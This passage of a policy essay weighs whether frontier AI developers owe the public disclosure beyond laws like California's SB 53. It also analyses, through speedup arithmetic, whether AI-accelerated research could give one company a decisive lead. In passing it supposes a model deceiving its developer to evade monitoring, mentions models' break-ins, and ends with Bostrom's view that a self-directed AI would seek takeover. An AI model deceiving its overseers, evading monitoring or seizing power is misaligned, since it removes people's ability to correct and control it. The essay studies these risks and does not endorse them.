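The race models suggest another reason for caution. Competitors who can read each other's methods end up closer together, and in the model of Armstrong and colleagues a race with no gap is the most dangerous kind, because the leader takes no safety precautions. Sharing methods would also make winning less valuable, which would reduce the danger, but the plan relies mainly on an agreement that both countries can check. If the United States published its developers' methods without such an agreement, it would narrow the gap and get no restraint from China in exchange. Defenders of secrecy are right to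 oppose that, though neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires it.

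## The argument that obeying the law is enough

Legislators in California and New York decided what frontier developers must disclose, and they left a good deal out. A developer can argue that it owes no more than these laws require, because voters elected the legislators who wrote them and a company that follows them acts legitimately. Anyone who thinks the rules are too weak can campaign to change them. If a company discloses more because activists pressed it to, or because its executives decided to on their own, voters didn't choose that result.

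This argument applies whether or not the withheld information has commercial value, so it covers an embarrassing accident as well as a training method. But it gives no reason to vote against a disclosure bill, because on this view companies owe whatever disclosure the legislature decides to require. It is also hard to reconcile with the claim that frontier developers owe no more disclosure than other companies, since California law already requires more disclosure from them than from most companies.

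The argument depends on four assumptions, each of which can be false: that legislators knew enough to choose, that the choice was really theirs, that leaving something out of a law amounts to permitting it, and that the company hasn't misled anyone.

### The grain merchant at Rhodes

The oldest version of this argument concerns food prices. In book 3 of *De Officiis* (*On Duties*), written in 44 BC, Cicero imagines an honest merchant bringing grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine. On the way, the merchant has seen other grain ships heading for the island. Cicero asks whether he must tell the Rhodians, even though he will then have to sell for less (quoted in Morley, 2009, *Ecology and economics*).

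Cicero attributes the two answers to Diogenes of Babylon, a head of the Stoic school, and his pupil Antipater of Tarsus. Čelkytė (2024) sets out their exchange in *The Stoics and Economic Rationality*. Antipater holds that the merchant should conceal nothing, while Diogenes thinks he may ask the higher price as long as he breaks no law and uses no trickery. Antipater replies that nature binds people in fellowship, so each person's benefit is the same as the community's.

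Diogenes then distinguishes concealing something (*celare*) from not mentioning it (*tacere*). He argues that knowledge of the gods would do the Rhodians more good than news of cheap grain, yet a man who doesn't mention the gods isn't deceiving anyone. Antipater replies that fellowship would require the man to share that knowledge too. Diogenes answers that nobody could then have private property, and the merchant should give his grain away instead of selling it.

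That is a good argument against a duty to disclose everything, but not against a duty to disclose some things. Cicero sided with Antipater. He agreed that silence alone isn't concealment, but thought it became concealment when a man, for his own profit, wanted others not to know something they had an interest in knowing.

Čelkytė points out that sea traders were often poor men in a deadly trade who gave it up once they had earned enough. This helps Diogenes's case, because he was partly defending an ordinary way of making a living. A frontier developer can't use that defense.

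The merchant's secret also differs from most of what people want AI developers to disclose. It concerns other people's ships, stops mattering once they dock, and costs the Rhodians only money. Cicero's next case is a closer comparison: a man sells a house that he knows is unhealthy and built of rotten timber. Diogenes would let him keep quiet about the defects, but Antipater would have him disclose them, and the Washington court that decided the termite case took Antipater's side. A developer that knows its model is dangerous resembles the owner of the house, except that many of the people at risk aren't its customers.

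Developers have sometimes gone beyond not mentioning things and done what even Diogenes might have called concealing. Vox reported in May 2024 that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign agreements not to criticize the company, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice.

### Friedman's rule

Friedman (1970), in *The Social Responsibility of Business is to Increase its Profits*, bases a similar position on democracy. He argues that an executive works for the owners, who usually want as much money as possible. An executive who spends some of it on a social cause is in effect taxing the owners and deciding how to use the proceeds, without having been elected to do either. Friedman objects on the same grounds to activists who push companies into such spending, saying that they have failed to persuade a majority and so seek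 "to attain by undemocratic procedures what they cannot attain by democratic procedures".

Publishing a valuable training method fits this description well because it spends the shareholders' money. Publishing safety test results usually costs them much less.

Friedman's essay names two limits on business besides the law, though people often quote him as if the law were the only one. Executives must follow the rules embodied in "ethical custom", and companies must compete "without deception or fraud". If publishing a safety report with each new model has become customary among frontier developers, a developer that stops doing so arguably breaks Friedman's rule even where no statute applies. But custom is a weak constraint, because the companies that follow it can also change it.

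Friedman accepts that some owners want something other than profit, and he has no objection to a proprietor who spends his own money on a good cause. This weakens the complaint in Anthropic's case, because its shareholders could read before investing that it was a public benefit corporation with duties to people other than them.

Friedman's practical objection doesn't apply to disclosure. He argues that executives are poor judges of how to fight inflation because running a company doesn't make anyone an expert on it. But a developer knows better than anyone what its unreleased model did last week, and legislators lack that knowledge.

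### A privilege to keep quiet

Caulfield (2021), in *None of Your Business Ethics*, argues that companies have a privilege to keep secrets, which means that they do nothing wrong by keeping quiet. A privilege is weaker than a right to secrecy, which would give other people a duty not to pry. The argument does not rely on democracy or on any right of companies to privacy.

His main argument is a thought experiment. A customer calls Apple's in-house architect and asks how many lamps are in the headquarters. The architect knows the number and would lose nothing by giving it, but doesn't seem to have a duty to answer. If secrecy were like lying, which is wrong unless something justifies it, the architect would need a justification for refusing.

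The architect's freedom to refuse does not seem to depend on the moment it takes to answer. Caulfield supposes that the answer could pass between two brain implants in a thousandth of a millisecond, or that giving it would make Apple money, and the architect still seems free to refuse. He adds that if losing a moment could cancel the duty to answer, perhaps the duty never existed. It follows that people who want information have to show why they are entitled to it.

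The lamp example helps developers less than they would like, because it shows only that curiosity creates no duty to disclose. Caulfield leaves the extent of the privilege open and treats disclosure as a means to an end. If a company must bring about some result and can do so without disclosing anything, it may stay silent. Suppose a developer learns that its model would help a stranger break into a hospital's computers. It has to prevent the harm, but it could do that by fixing the model, and then on this view it might not have to tell anyone.

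However, outsiders can't see whether a company has fixed its model. Caulfield would answer that this is a reason for a law, not for a moral duty on well-behaved companies. He calls transparency a "bad man" policy, meant mainly for companies that don't do what they should. In his test case, he argues that employers have no general moral duty to publish what they pay, but he takes no position on whether the law should make them. This defense of secrecy therefore leaves legislators free to require extensive disclosure. It also gives companies only a privilege to keep information secret, so they have no grounds for complaint if a journalist tries to uncover it.

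### Can a company borrow the state's right to secrecy?

Governments keep secrets too, and Mokrosinska (2018) argues in *Why states have no right to privacy* that a democratic state can have a right to secrecy, even though voters can't approve a program they know nothing about. On this view, citizens have reason to obey a democratic decision because of how the state reached it, whatever it contains. If they authorize the procedure rather than the content, they can authorize decisions that the state keeps secret from them, within limits they have set.

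Mokrosinska's *The People's Right to Know and State Secrecy* (2018) makes an argument that is more useful to developers. Even if people have a human right to information, they disagree about what it covers, so someone has to decide. In a democracy the legislature does this, and its decision also determines what may be kept from the public. In support, she cites a 2013 case in which a Belgrade organization sought records from Serbia's intelligence agency. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the agency because it had defied a disclosure order under Serbia's own information law. A developer could say that SB 53 likewise defines what Californians are entitled to know about its models.

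A state has a right to secrecy because its citizens authorize it to govern and can hold it to account. The public didn't elect the frontier developers and can't vote out their boards. A defender of the argument can reply that a company with no authority over the public doesn't need the public's authorization. Mokrosinska says a stockbroker who loses a client's money can't call the losses a private matter, but the public isn't a developer's client. This reply works as long as a developer has only ordinary commercial power.

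A legislature can also use its own authority to let companies keep secrets, as it does through trade secret law. A developer that relies on that authority should have to accept its limits. Mokrosinska defends only shallow secrets, where people know that a secret exists but not what is in it. She argues that a deep secret, which outsiders don't even suspect, can't have democratic authority because nobody can demand an account of something they have never thought of. She applies this even to the Manhattan Project, which may have been justified but in her view wasn't democratic.

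Shallow secrets need checking too. Mokrosinska suggests oversight committees that include the opposition, as in Germany, where the majority and minority parties take turns chairing the committee that oversees the intelligence services.

SB 53 comes fairly close to this standard for redactions, because it requires developers to describe what they remove. But a powerful model that a developer uses only internally, has never mentioned and doesn't have to report would be a deep secret.

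### A right to know about danger

In *Transparency rights, technology, and trust*, Elia (2009) argues that a company may owe information to the people at risk even if it never agreed to provide it. Elia thinks rights protect not only liberty but also basic interests such as health, safety and fair treatment, and that people need information to defend those interests. If rights protected only liberty, a company would owe outsiders information only when it had agreed to provide it, for example by joining the United Nations Global Compact.

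Elia's right can give way to a company's need to stay competitive or to other people's privacy. Outsiders have a much stronger claim to a company's environmental audits than to its employees' blogs, which it may usually keep behind a firewall. The right can also require a company to find things out. Elia suggests that mortgage companies violated people's right to know by not keeping better records, if such records would have let them value their "toxic assets" in the financial crisis. By that reasoning, a developer can't escape the duty to disclose by not testing its model.

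Elia and Caulfield disagree less than one might expect. Both treat disclosure as a means to something else, and neither would require Apple to tell a stranger how many lamps it has. The harder question for Elia is who should weigh public safety against a developer's competitive position. If the developer's managers do it, they become the unelected civil servants that Friedman warned about, and they have an obvious interest in the result. It would be better for a legislature to do it. That supports the argument that obeying the law is enough, but only where the legislature has actually weighed the matter.

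### Does openness win people over?

Some people hope companies will disclose voluntarily because openness builds trust, which makes them money. Elia doubts this will work in every industry. A bank might need openness to win back customers after a crisis, while a drug company might lose sales by publishing more about its trials.

Experiments on public bodies give only mixed support to the hope that openness increases acceptance. In *When Does Transparency Generate Legitimacy?*, De Fine Licht and colleagues (2014) showed people short descriptions of decisions in schools. Openness could make people more willing to accept how a decision was made. But decision makers who met behind closed doors and then carefully explained themselves usually gained as much acceptance as those who met in the open. Full openness gained more only when the discussion came close to an ideal of reasoned debate.

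De Fine Licht's *Policy Area as a Potential Moderator of Transparency Effects* (2014) found that openness was less likely to help when a decision involved trade-offs with human life or well-being, as many decisions about AI safety do. *The Effect of Transparency on Trust in Government* (Grimmelikhuijsen and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment in the Netherlands and South Korea that found weak and sometimes negative effects.

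So a developer can't count on gaining the public's trust by disclosing more. But these experiments measured whether people accept a decision, and people may accept a company's conduct only because they don't know about it. A fall in trust after a disclosure might mean that people had trusted the company too much.

### What legislators didn't know

Legislators can't choose to leave something unregulated if they don't know it exists. SB 53 uses a threshold of 10^26 training operations as a proxy for how capable a model is likely to be. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic published *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, in which its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer operations than that. Public estimates of the computing behind Claude models had typically been too high.

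So Anthropic could release some of the world's most capable models without owing the report that SB 53 requires with each new frontier model. Anthropic publishes safety reports on its models anyway, but it could stop doing so for these. If one of them deceived Anthropic to get around monitoring, the company wouldn't have to report that either.

A fixed threshold also becomes weaker over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, matching a model that once took 10^26 operations would, *t* years later, take

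$$\frac{10^{26}}{6^{t}}$$

operations. That is about 1.7 × 10^25 after one year and 2.8 × 10^24 after two. The European Union presumes that a model needs its stricter safety rules above 10^25 operations, so its law may cover models that California's misses, but its threshold will weaken in the same way.

Defenders can reply that every law has gaps and that legislators expect them. SB 53 requires a state agency to recommend updates to the law's definitions every year, starting by 2027. Legislators can also hold hearings. If companies had to guess what better-informed legislators would have wanted, no company could be sure what it owed.

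This is a good reply for most gaps, but here only the developers had the real figures, and anyone relying on public estimates would have thought the law covered more than it did. A developer that gives legislators such a fact, in confidence if necessary, still leaves the decision to the voters' representatives, who can then make it knowingly. Kaplan's statement did roughly this, though it came more than a year after the governor signed SB 53.

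### Companies that help write the rules

Friedman wrote of business staying within "the rules of the game", but AI companies try to influence those rules. In lobbying filings, OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024, up from $260,000 in 2023, and Anthropic reported $720,000, up from $280,000. They and their investors have put far more into elections. In August 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that backers including Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were putting more than $100 million into Leading the Future, a network of campaign groups that opposes strict AI regulation. In February 2026, Anthropic announced it was giving $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who want AI safeguards.

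Companies also try to shape what laws contain, as BSA did with its objection about clerical errors in SB 53. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, again asked the federal government at the end of November 2026 to impose his proposed rules on all frontier developers.

A company that successfully lobbies against a disclosure duty can't simply present the result as the voters' independent judgment. Defenders can answer that the Constitution protects lobbying, that people on the other side lobby too, and that legislators need advice from people who understand the technology. BSA's complaint about clerical errors was reasonable, and SB 53 passed despite opposition from trade groups. Some companies ask for more regulation, although a leading company may gain from rules that burden its rivals.

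Lobbying alone doesn't make a law illegitimate, but it does more damage when a company relies on facts that nobody else can check. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, a lawyer who appears before a judge without the other side present must reveal all the important facts, including those that hurt the client. A developer is in much the same position if it tells legislators that a duty is unnecessary while withholding test results that suggest otherwise. It could show them the results in confidence.

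### Gaps and permissions

SB 53 explicitly lets developers redact trade secrets, so legislators considered that kind of secrecy and allowed it. The break-ins by Anthropic's models probably fell outside the law's definition of a reportable incident, but that doesn't mean legislators decided the public shouldn't hear about them.

Defenders have a serious reason to treat a gap in the law as permission. In a free country, people may do what the law doesn't forbid, and the state shouldn't punish a company for withholding information that no law required it to disclose. But a company can act badly even when the state shouldn't punish it. Cicero thought the grain merchant and the seller of the unhealthy house were both wrong to keep quiet, and in the same passage he admitted that civil law couldn't cover every such silence.

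Mokrosinska's point about the legislature drawing the line therefore helps developers only where legislators have drawn one. But a gap in the law doesn't create a duty to disclose, so people who want the information still have to explain why they are owed it, perhaps by showing that it concerns a danger to them, as Elia would require. The developer then has to answer that explanation and can't just point out that no statute applies.

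### Rules the public can't read

Sometimes the public can't check whether a company is following the rules. In June 2026, President Trump signed an order that led to a voluntary framework for government review of powerful AI models before release. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration finished the framework by August 1 and showed it to selected companies, but generally not to smaller or open-source developers. More than 25 organizations from the left and right asked the White House to publish it, arguing that secrecy entrenches the biggest developers. In early November, The Information reported that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

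The public learns very little from a developer's claim that it follows this framework, even if the claim is true. Congress didn't pass the framework, and voters can't judge whether it requires enough of developers. Mokrosinska would count it as only a shallow secret, since everyone knows it exists. But she accepts that a rule has no authority over the people it is meant to guide if they can't learn what it requires. The big developers have seen the framework, while a small developer preparing to release a powerful model may not know what the government expects.

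Officials may have good reasons for some of the secrecy. If the framework describes tests for hacking skills, publishing them could help a developer train a model to pass without making it safer. The framework is also voluntary, so in theory nobody can break it, though companies may not feel free to ignore it. In June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw its two most advanced models, and an October Lawfare analysis described the result as a de facto licensing system.

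The risk of gaming the tests is a reason to withhold the tests, but not the rules about which models need review or what happens when one fails. Mokrosinska discusses the political theorist Dennis Thompson's proposal that officials should disclose that they are keeping something secret, why, and by what process. The White House could publish that much without revealing the tests.

### True statements that mislead

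Diogenes forbids the merchant to use trickery, Friedman forbids deception and fraud, and Chief Justice Marshall drew a similar line in the tobacco case. But a company can mislead without lying, by telling half-truths. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that one of the main rules against securities fraud covers half-truths but not pure silence. Justice Sotomayor illustrated the difference with a child who ate a whole cake. Not telling his parents is silence, and telling them he had dessert is a half-truth.

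Suppose a developer publishes a careful report showing that its new model gives hackers little help, while a much stronger model is already in use inside the company. Every sentence in the report is true, but legislators may still conclude that the company has nothing dangerous yet and put off acting. A rule against misleading investors may not protect legislators, because they aren't buying shares.

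Caulfield considers a mild remedy for deep secrets. If customers assume that an online shop charges everyone the same price, the shop could tell them that it may or may not do so. A developer could likewise state that it may or may not have stronger models than the one described. This would burden the developer very little and would correct a false assumption. SpaceX's disclaimer about its risk factors works similarly. But a hospital that a model might attack could do very little with such a statement, whereas a shopper could compare prices elsewhere.

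Elia warns that partial disclosure could be worse than none. In psychological studies, people relaxed when someone disclosed a conflict of interest, and the person who disclosed it seemed to feel freer to pursue that interest. Elia adds that companies may not behave as individuals do.

Developers have a strong objection to any rule about half-truths. Every report leaves something out, so a rule that penalizes companies for omissions in their safety reports, but not for publishing nothing, gives them a reason to stop publishing. SB 53 reduces this problem by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith from its ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk.

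Legislators could require every large developer to answer the same questions, so that none could avoid trouble by saying nothing. One question could be whether the developer is using a model internally that is more capable than any it has released. Developers could answer confidentially where necessary.

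## Whether one company could get decisively ahead

Some people think the public has little to fear from what developers keep secret, because no developer could get a decisive lead. They argue that if OpenAI used a secret model to gain power over its competitors, Anthropic or Google would soon have one about as good, and the government would still be stronger than any of them. This argument doesn't cover accidents, which a company in last place can cause as easily as the leader. But if it's right, it removes the most alarming reason for wanting to know what developers do in private.

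Frontier AI companies train on similar chips, hire one another's researchers and read many of the same papers, so a good idea at one often turns up at the others within months. Testing ideas also takes a great deal of computing power, and a company that suddenly wants five times as much can't get it quickly.

### How close the companies are

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* combines many benchmarks into a single scale. When Lee compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, GPT-6 Astra led the index with 166 points, two more than Fable 5.1. Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026, and it set a record of 174. *The Epoch Brief - November 11, 2026* by then put GPT-6 Astra at 169, which gave Anthropic a five-point lead over OpenAI. That lead lasted about a week, until November 17, when *How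 good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) put OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra roughly level with Fable 5.2.

Epoch AI found in September that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so five points are worth

$$\frac{5}{14} \times 12 \approx 4.3 \text{ months}$$

of progress. The conversion assumes that a point means the same amount of progress anywhere on the scale, that the best score keeps rising at its usual rate, and that the scores are accurate. The last assumption is shaky, since the three points between the two figures for GPT-6 Astra would be worth 2.6 months. The rate may have changed too. Anthropic keeps its own version of the index, on which dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, uses a recent trend of 29 points a year. If the two scales are comparable, five points at that rate take only two months.

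The conversion also gives the time the industry usually needs to gain five points, but a particular rival may need much less. OpenAI, for example, had evidently almost finished its next model when Anthropic took the lead.

The leader can differ by subject. Lee found that GPT-6 Astra set a record in mathematics but trailed Fable 5.1 in software engineering by three points. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026), Kan, Megalaa and colleagues ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on a new benchmark of 206 tasks from fields such as law and chip design, but thought it was bad at software engineering. A company that wants its models to speed up its own research would presumably accept a lower score in law for a slightly higher one in software engineering.

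Models whose weights anyone can download are somewhat further back. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated that the best of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was about three months behind the best closed models on sale. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In cybersecurity, Epoch AI found a gap of six to seven months (*Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026).

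The United States leads China by only three months, but Moonshot got some help from distillation, so the gap would probably grow if American developers stopped selling their best models. The gap between models on sale may therefore differ from the gap between companies that keep their best models to themselves.

### How large a lead would be decisive

The best-known account of this question is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He calls an advantage decisive if it would let its holder achieve complete world domination. That standard is very high, since a company could escape the control of its rivals and its own government without being able to rule the world.

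Bostrom argues that whether one project gets decisively ahead depends on its head start and on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that transition takes days or weeks, a project with a lead of a few months will probably complete it before any other project begins. If it takes decades, many projects will go through it at the same time. If it takes months or a few years, either could happen.

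To judge what head start is normal, Bostrom looked at earlier technology races, mostly between the United States and the Soviet Union. The second country usually arrived between a few months and a few years after the first. The dates for five of those technologies are:

| Technology | First | Second | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | United States, July 1945 | Soviet Union, August 1949 | 4 years |
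| Hydrogen bomb | United States, November 1952 | Soviet Union, August 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite | Soviet Union, October 1957 | United States, January 1958 | 4 months |
| Person in space | Soviet Union, April 1961 | United States, May 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Missile with several separately aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | About 5 years |

Some of these lags depend on what counts as second. The Soviet bomb of 1953 used a weaker design than the American one, and the Soviet Union didn't test a comparable bomb until November 1955. The first American in space didn't orbit the Earth, and no American did until February 1962.

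AI companies have recently been about as close together in time as the Soviet Union and the United States were in launching their first satellites. According to Bostrom, a lead that short is decisive only if AI improves extremely fast, so the sceptics' case depends on how much AI can speed up AI research.

### The arithmetic of a research speedup

Suppose that one company's AI lets it make progress *s* times as fast as usual, while its rivals continue at the usual rate. After *t* months, the company has made *st* months of ordinary progress and its rivals have made *t*. If the rivals use AI too and run at *r* times the usual rate, they have made *rt*. The company's gain is then

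$$(s-1)\,t \quad \text{or, if rivals also speed up,} \quad (s-r)\,t$$

| Leader's speed (*s*) | Rivals' speed (*r*) | Months (*t*) | Gain, in months of ordinary progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 1 | 6 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 12 | 12 |
| 5 | 1 | 6 | 24 |
| 5 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

If a company progresses at 1.5 times the normal pace (*s* = 1.5), it gains three months on its rivals in half a year, which is less than the 4.3 months that OpenAI made up in November. At five times the normal pace (*s* = 5), it gains two years in the same period, unless its rivals are nearly as fast.

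Now suppose the rivals learn the leader's method after *d* months, by stealing it or working it out for themselves, and can use it just as well. From then on everyone runs at *s* and the gap stops growing:

$$\text{gap} = (s-1)\,d \qquad \text{time rivals need to cover it} = \frac{(s-1)\,d}{s}$$

If *s* is 5 and the rivals need three months (*d*) to learn the method, the gap is 12 months of ordinary progress. Once they have the method, the rivals move five times as fast as usual, so they reach the leader's present position in 2.4 months. That time is always shorter than *d*, which supports the sceptics, because a company whose method leaks within three months can't stay more than three months ahead.

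The calculation is too favorable to the rivals in some ways, though. They may not have enough computing power to use the method at full speed. And if the leader's method keeps improving, the version they copied will already be out of date, so *s* stays above *r*.

### How fast research is going at Anthropic

The best estimate of *s* comes from METR. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen people. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that Anthropic is probably improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

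The estimate is very uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's version of the index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. Outsiders also can't check the reasoning behind the 80%, because before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster.

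A speedup of two in progress requires a much larger speedup from researchers. Cotra (2026) estimates how much larger in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Progress comes partly from larger training runs, so doubling it through better methods alone means finding those methods two to three times as fast. Finding methods takes computing power for experiments as well as labor. If both matter equally and only labor increases, labor has to increase by the square of that speedup, or about four to nine times. Easy ideas also run out sooner when research goes faster, so Cotra's rough guess for Anthropic today is ten. Anthropic's employees informally report about 12. A company with an *s* of 2 can therefore truthfully say that AI makes its staff ten times as productive.

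In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues take METR's figures to mean that AI alone makes Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast as it used to be. If its rivals had no speedup, Anthropic would gain 8.4 months of ordinary progress on them each year and would need almost three years to gain 24 months. But its rivals surely have some speedup. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI has begun to build better AI across the industry. If AI makes the rivals' progress 1.5 times as fast, Anthropic gains 2.4 months a year.

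So today's speedup isn't nearly enough for a decisive lead, but the AI Futures Project is worried because it expects the speedup to grow. Everyone who worked on the update now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. The pace of progress had badly surprised them. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model gave under a 4% chance that progress would be going 1.7 times as fast by November. A year earlier, their forecasts had moved in the opposite direction. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than their previous model had, partly because they had come to expect smaller speedups. It's reasonable to revise a forecast on new evidence, but forecasts that move this far in a year shouldn't make anyone confident about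 2027.

Another possible explanation for the acceleration is that Anthropic got the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning a year after OpenAI did. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024), points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody credited OpenAI's speedup to AI doing the research, because the models of 2024 weren't good enough. METR agrees that causes other than AI probably mattered in late 2025, but thinks AI explains most of what is happening now.

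### Whether computing power limits the speedup

Even a company with unlimited AI researchers has to test their ideas, which takes computing power. If labor can't replace experiments, *s* will stop rising however good the AI gets. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, *σ*. It is zero if a company needs labor and computing power in fixed proportions, and it rises as one becomes easier to replace with the other.

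Suppose that labor and computing power matter equally at first, and that the company has no way to get more computing power. If *σ* is below 1, unlimited labor can speed up the search for better methods by at most

$$2^{\sigma/(1-\sigma)}$$

| *σ* | Largest possible speedup |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 (none) |
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.67 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 16 |
| 1 or more | No limit |

A small error in *σ* can therefore decide whether a company could ever reach *s* = 5. Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to estimate *σ* in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their basic model gave about 2.6, which means there is no limit on *s*. When they allowed for useful experiments getting bigger as the best models do, the same data gave about zero, which means extra labor is useless.

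METR's findings are hard to reconcile with zero. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that since labor has already roughly doubled the speed of progress, computing power can't be as strict a limit as some economists believed. But Davidson thinks there could still be a limit somewhat higher up, which always seemed more plausible to him. In the table, a company that has doubled its speed can't have a *σ* much below 0.5, but it could still have one of 0.67, which would limit its speedup to a factor of 4.

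Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, questions whether labor did the doubling. METR is confident that Anthropic's training runs didn't grow unusually fast. Tadepalli is concerned with the computing power used for experiments, which a company with faster researchers has every reason to increase. In the model Tadepalli uses,

$$\text{rate of software progress} \propto (\text{labor})^{0.55} \times (\text{research computing power})^{0.45}$$

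To make software progress 2.5 times as fast with labor alone, a company needs 5.3 times as much labor. If it also doubles its research computing power, it needs only 3 times as much labor. Tadepalli concludes that AI accounts for less than half of Anthropic's acceleration. AI alone would then have made Anthropic less than about 1.5 times as fast, which is below even a limit of 2.

This would help the sceptics, because chips are much harder to hide than a training method, and rivals can buy them too. But a company that found much better algorithms could pull ahead of a rival with just as many chips. Anthropic's Kaplan calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research, yet also says that better algorithms have contributed most to recent gains in capability.

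Forethought, a research organization where Davidson works, has modeled what happens once AI can do all of a company's research. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Eth and Davidson ask how much AI software improves each time the total research effort behind it doubles. Better software provides more and better AI researchers, who then improve it further. If one doubling of effort produces more than one doubling in software quality, each doubling of quality comes sooner than the last, even with no new chips. At 1.2 doublings of quality per doubling of effort, each takes about 11% less time than the one before, while at 0.8, each takes 19% longer and progress slows.

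In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025) roughly estimated a 60% chance that full automation would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten. Three years of progress in one year is an average *s* of 3, which would put the company 24 months ahead of rivals that hadn't automated their research. Ten years of progress in one would put it 108 months ahead.

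These are judgments about an event that hasn't happened. After reading METR's findings, Davidson thought accelerating progress was more likely than before but that it "still could go either way". *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) shows how much a forecast can depend on how quickly AI gets better at judging whether an improvement in a test will be worth anything in the real world. ronbodkin assumes this happens slowly, because real-world value is hard to measure, and the model predicts AI that beats top experts at nearly everything in February 2029. If AI learns this judgment as quickly as the AI Futures Project assumes, the date moves to June 2027.

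Researchers don't agree either. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 of them in August and September 2025, just before Anthropic's progress sped up. The academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than the researchers at frontier companies. The company researchers know more about what their models can do, but they may also be more inclined to believe their work will transform the world.

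Companies have evidence that could narrow this disagreement. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (2026), Davidson asks them to publish how much each new method helps at different sizes of training run, since a method that works only in huge runs is harder to find with limited computing power. METR saw no bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis. Anthropic has a good reason to keep it from rivals, but anyone who says that secrecy is harmless because computing power will limit the leader is relying on facts that companies keep secret.

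### Why narrow gaps in the past are weak evidence

Until recently, people did nearly all AI research, so no company could do it much faster than another for long. When two companies' speeds, *s* and *r*, are both close to 1, the gap between them, (*s* − *r*)*t*, stays small however long the race lasts, and the companies swap places with each release. We would have seen the same narrow gaps whether or not AI could later give one company a speed of 5.

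The best historical evidence for the sceptics comes from the one period when the companies' speeds differed. If nostalgebraist is right, OpenAI ran at about twice its old speed for roughly a year before Anthropic sped up. By the arithmetic above, OpenAI should have gained about twelve months of ordinary progress. It did overtake the others and stay ahead for a while, but Anthropic caught up, so a company can evidently double its speed for a year without getting a decisive lead.

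But that speedup came from a new training technique that other companies could adopt, and OpenAI's lead didn't make its next discovery much easier. When models do the research, however, the company with the best model also has the best researchers, which help it build a better model. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, call this a "winner takes all" dynamic, in which the leading companies are best able to extend their lead.

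A company can use this advantage without selling the model, and selling it would give rivals the same help. In 12 of the interviews by Field and colleagues, researchers brought up competitive advantage as a reason to keep such models private. In 10, they mentioned the shortage of computing power, since chips used to serve customers can't run experiments at the same time. But a company that stops serving customers loses the revenue that pays for its chips, and financial pressure also came up in 10 interviews.

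If AI progress speeds up, rivals' models could become much weaker than the leader's, even if every rival stays exactly three months behind. At ordinary speed, three months of progress is worth 3.5 points on Epoch AI's index. At five times that speed, three months would bring fifteen months of ordinary progress, or 17.5 points.

### From a technical lead to power

A company with a much better model would still have to use it to gain control over others. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years and didn't take over the world, though a few people, including the philosopher Bertrand Russell, suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war while the monopoly lasted. The United States had few bombs at first, and using them would have had serious consequences. Bostrom argues that people with a decisive advantage might not use it because they are content with less than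 total control, disagree with one another, or doubt that the attempt will work. He thinks an AI acting for itself would have fewer of these reservations.

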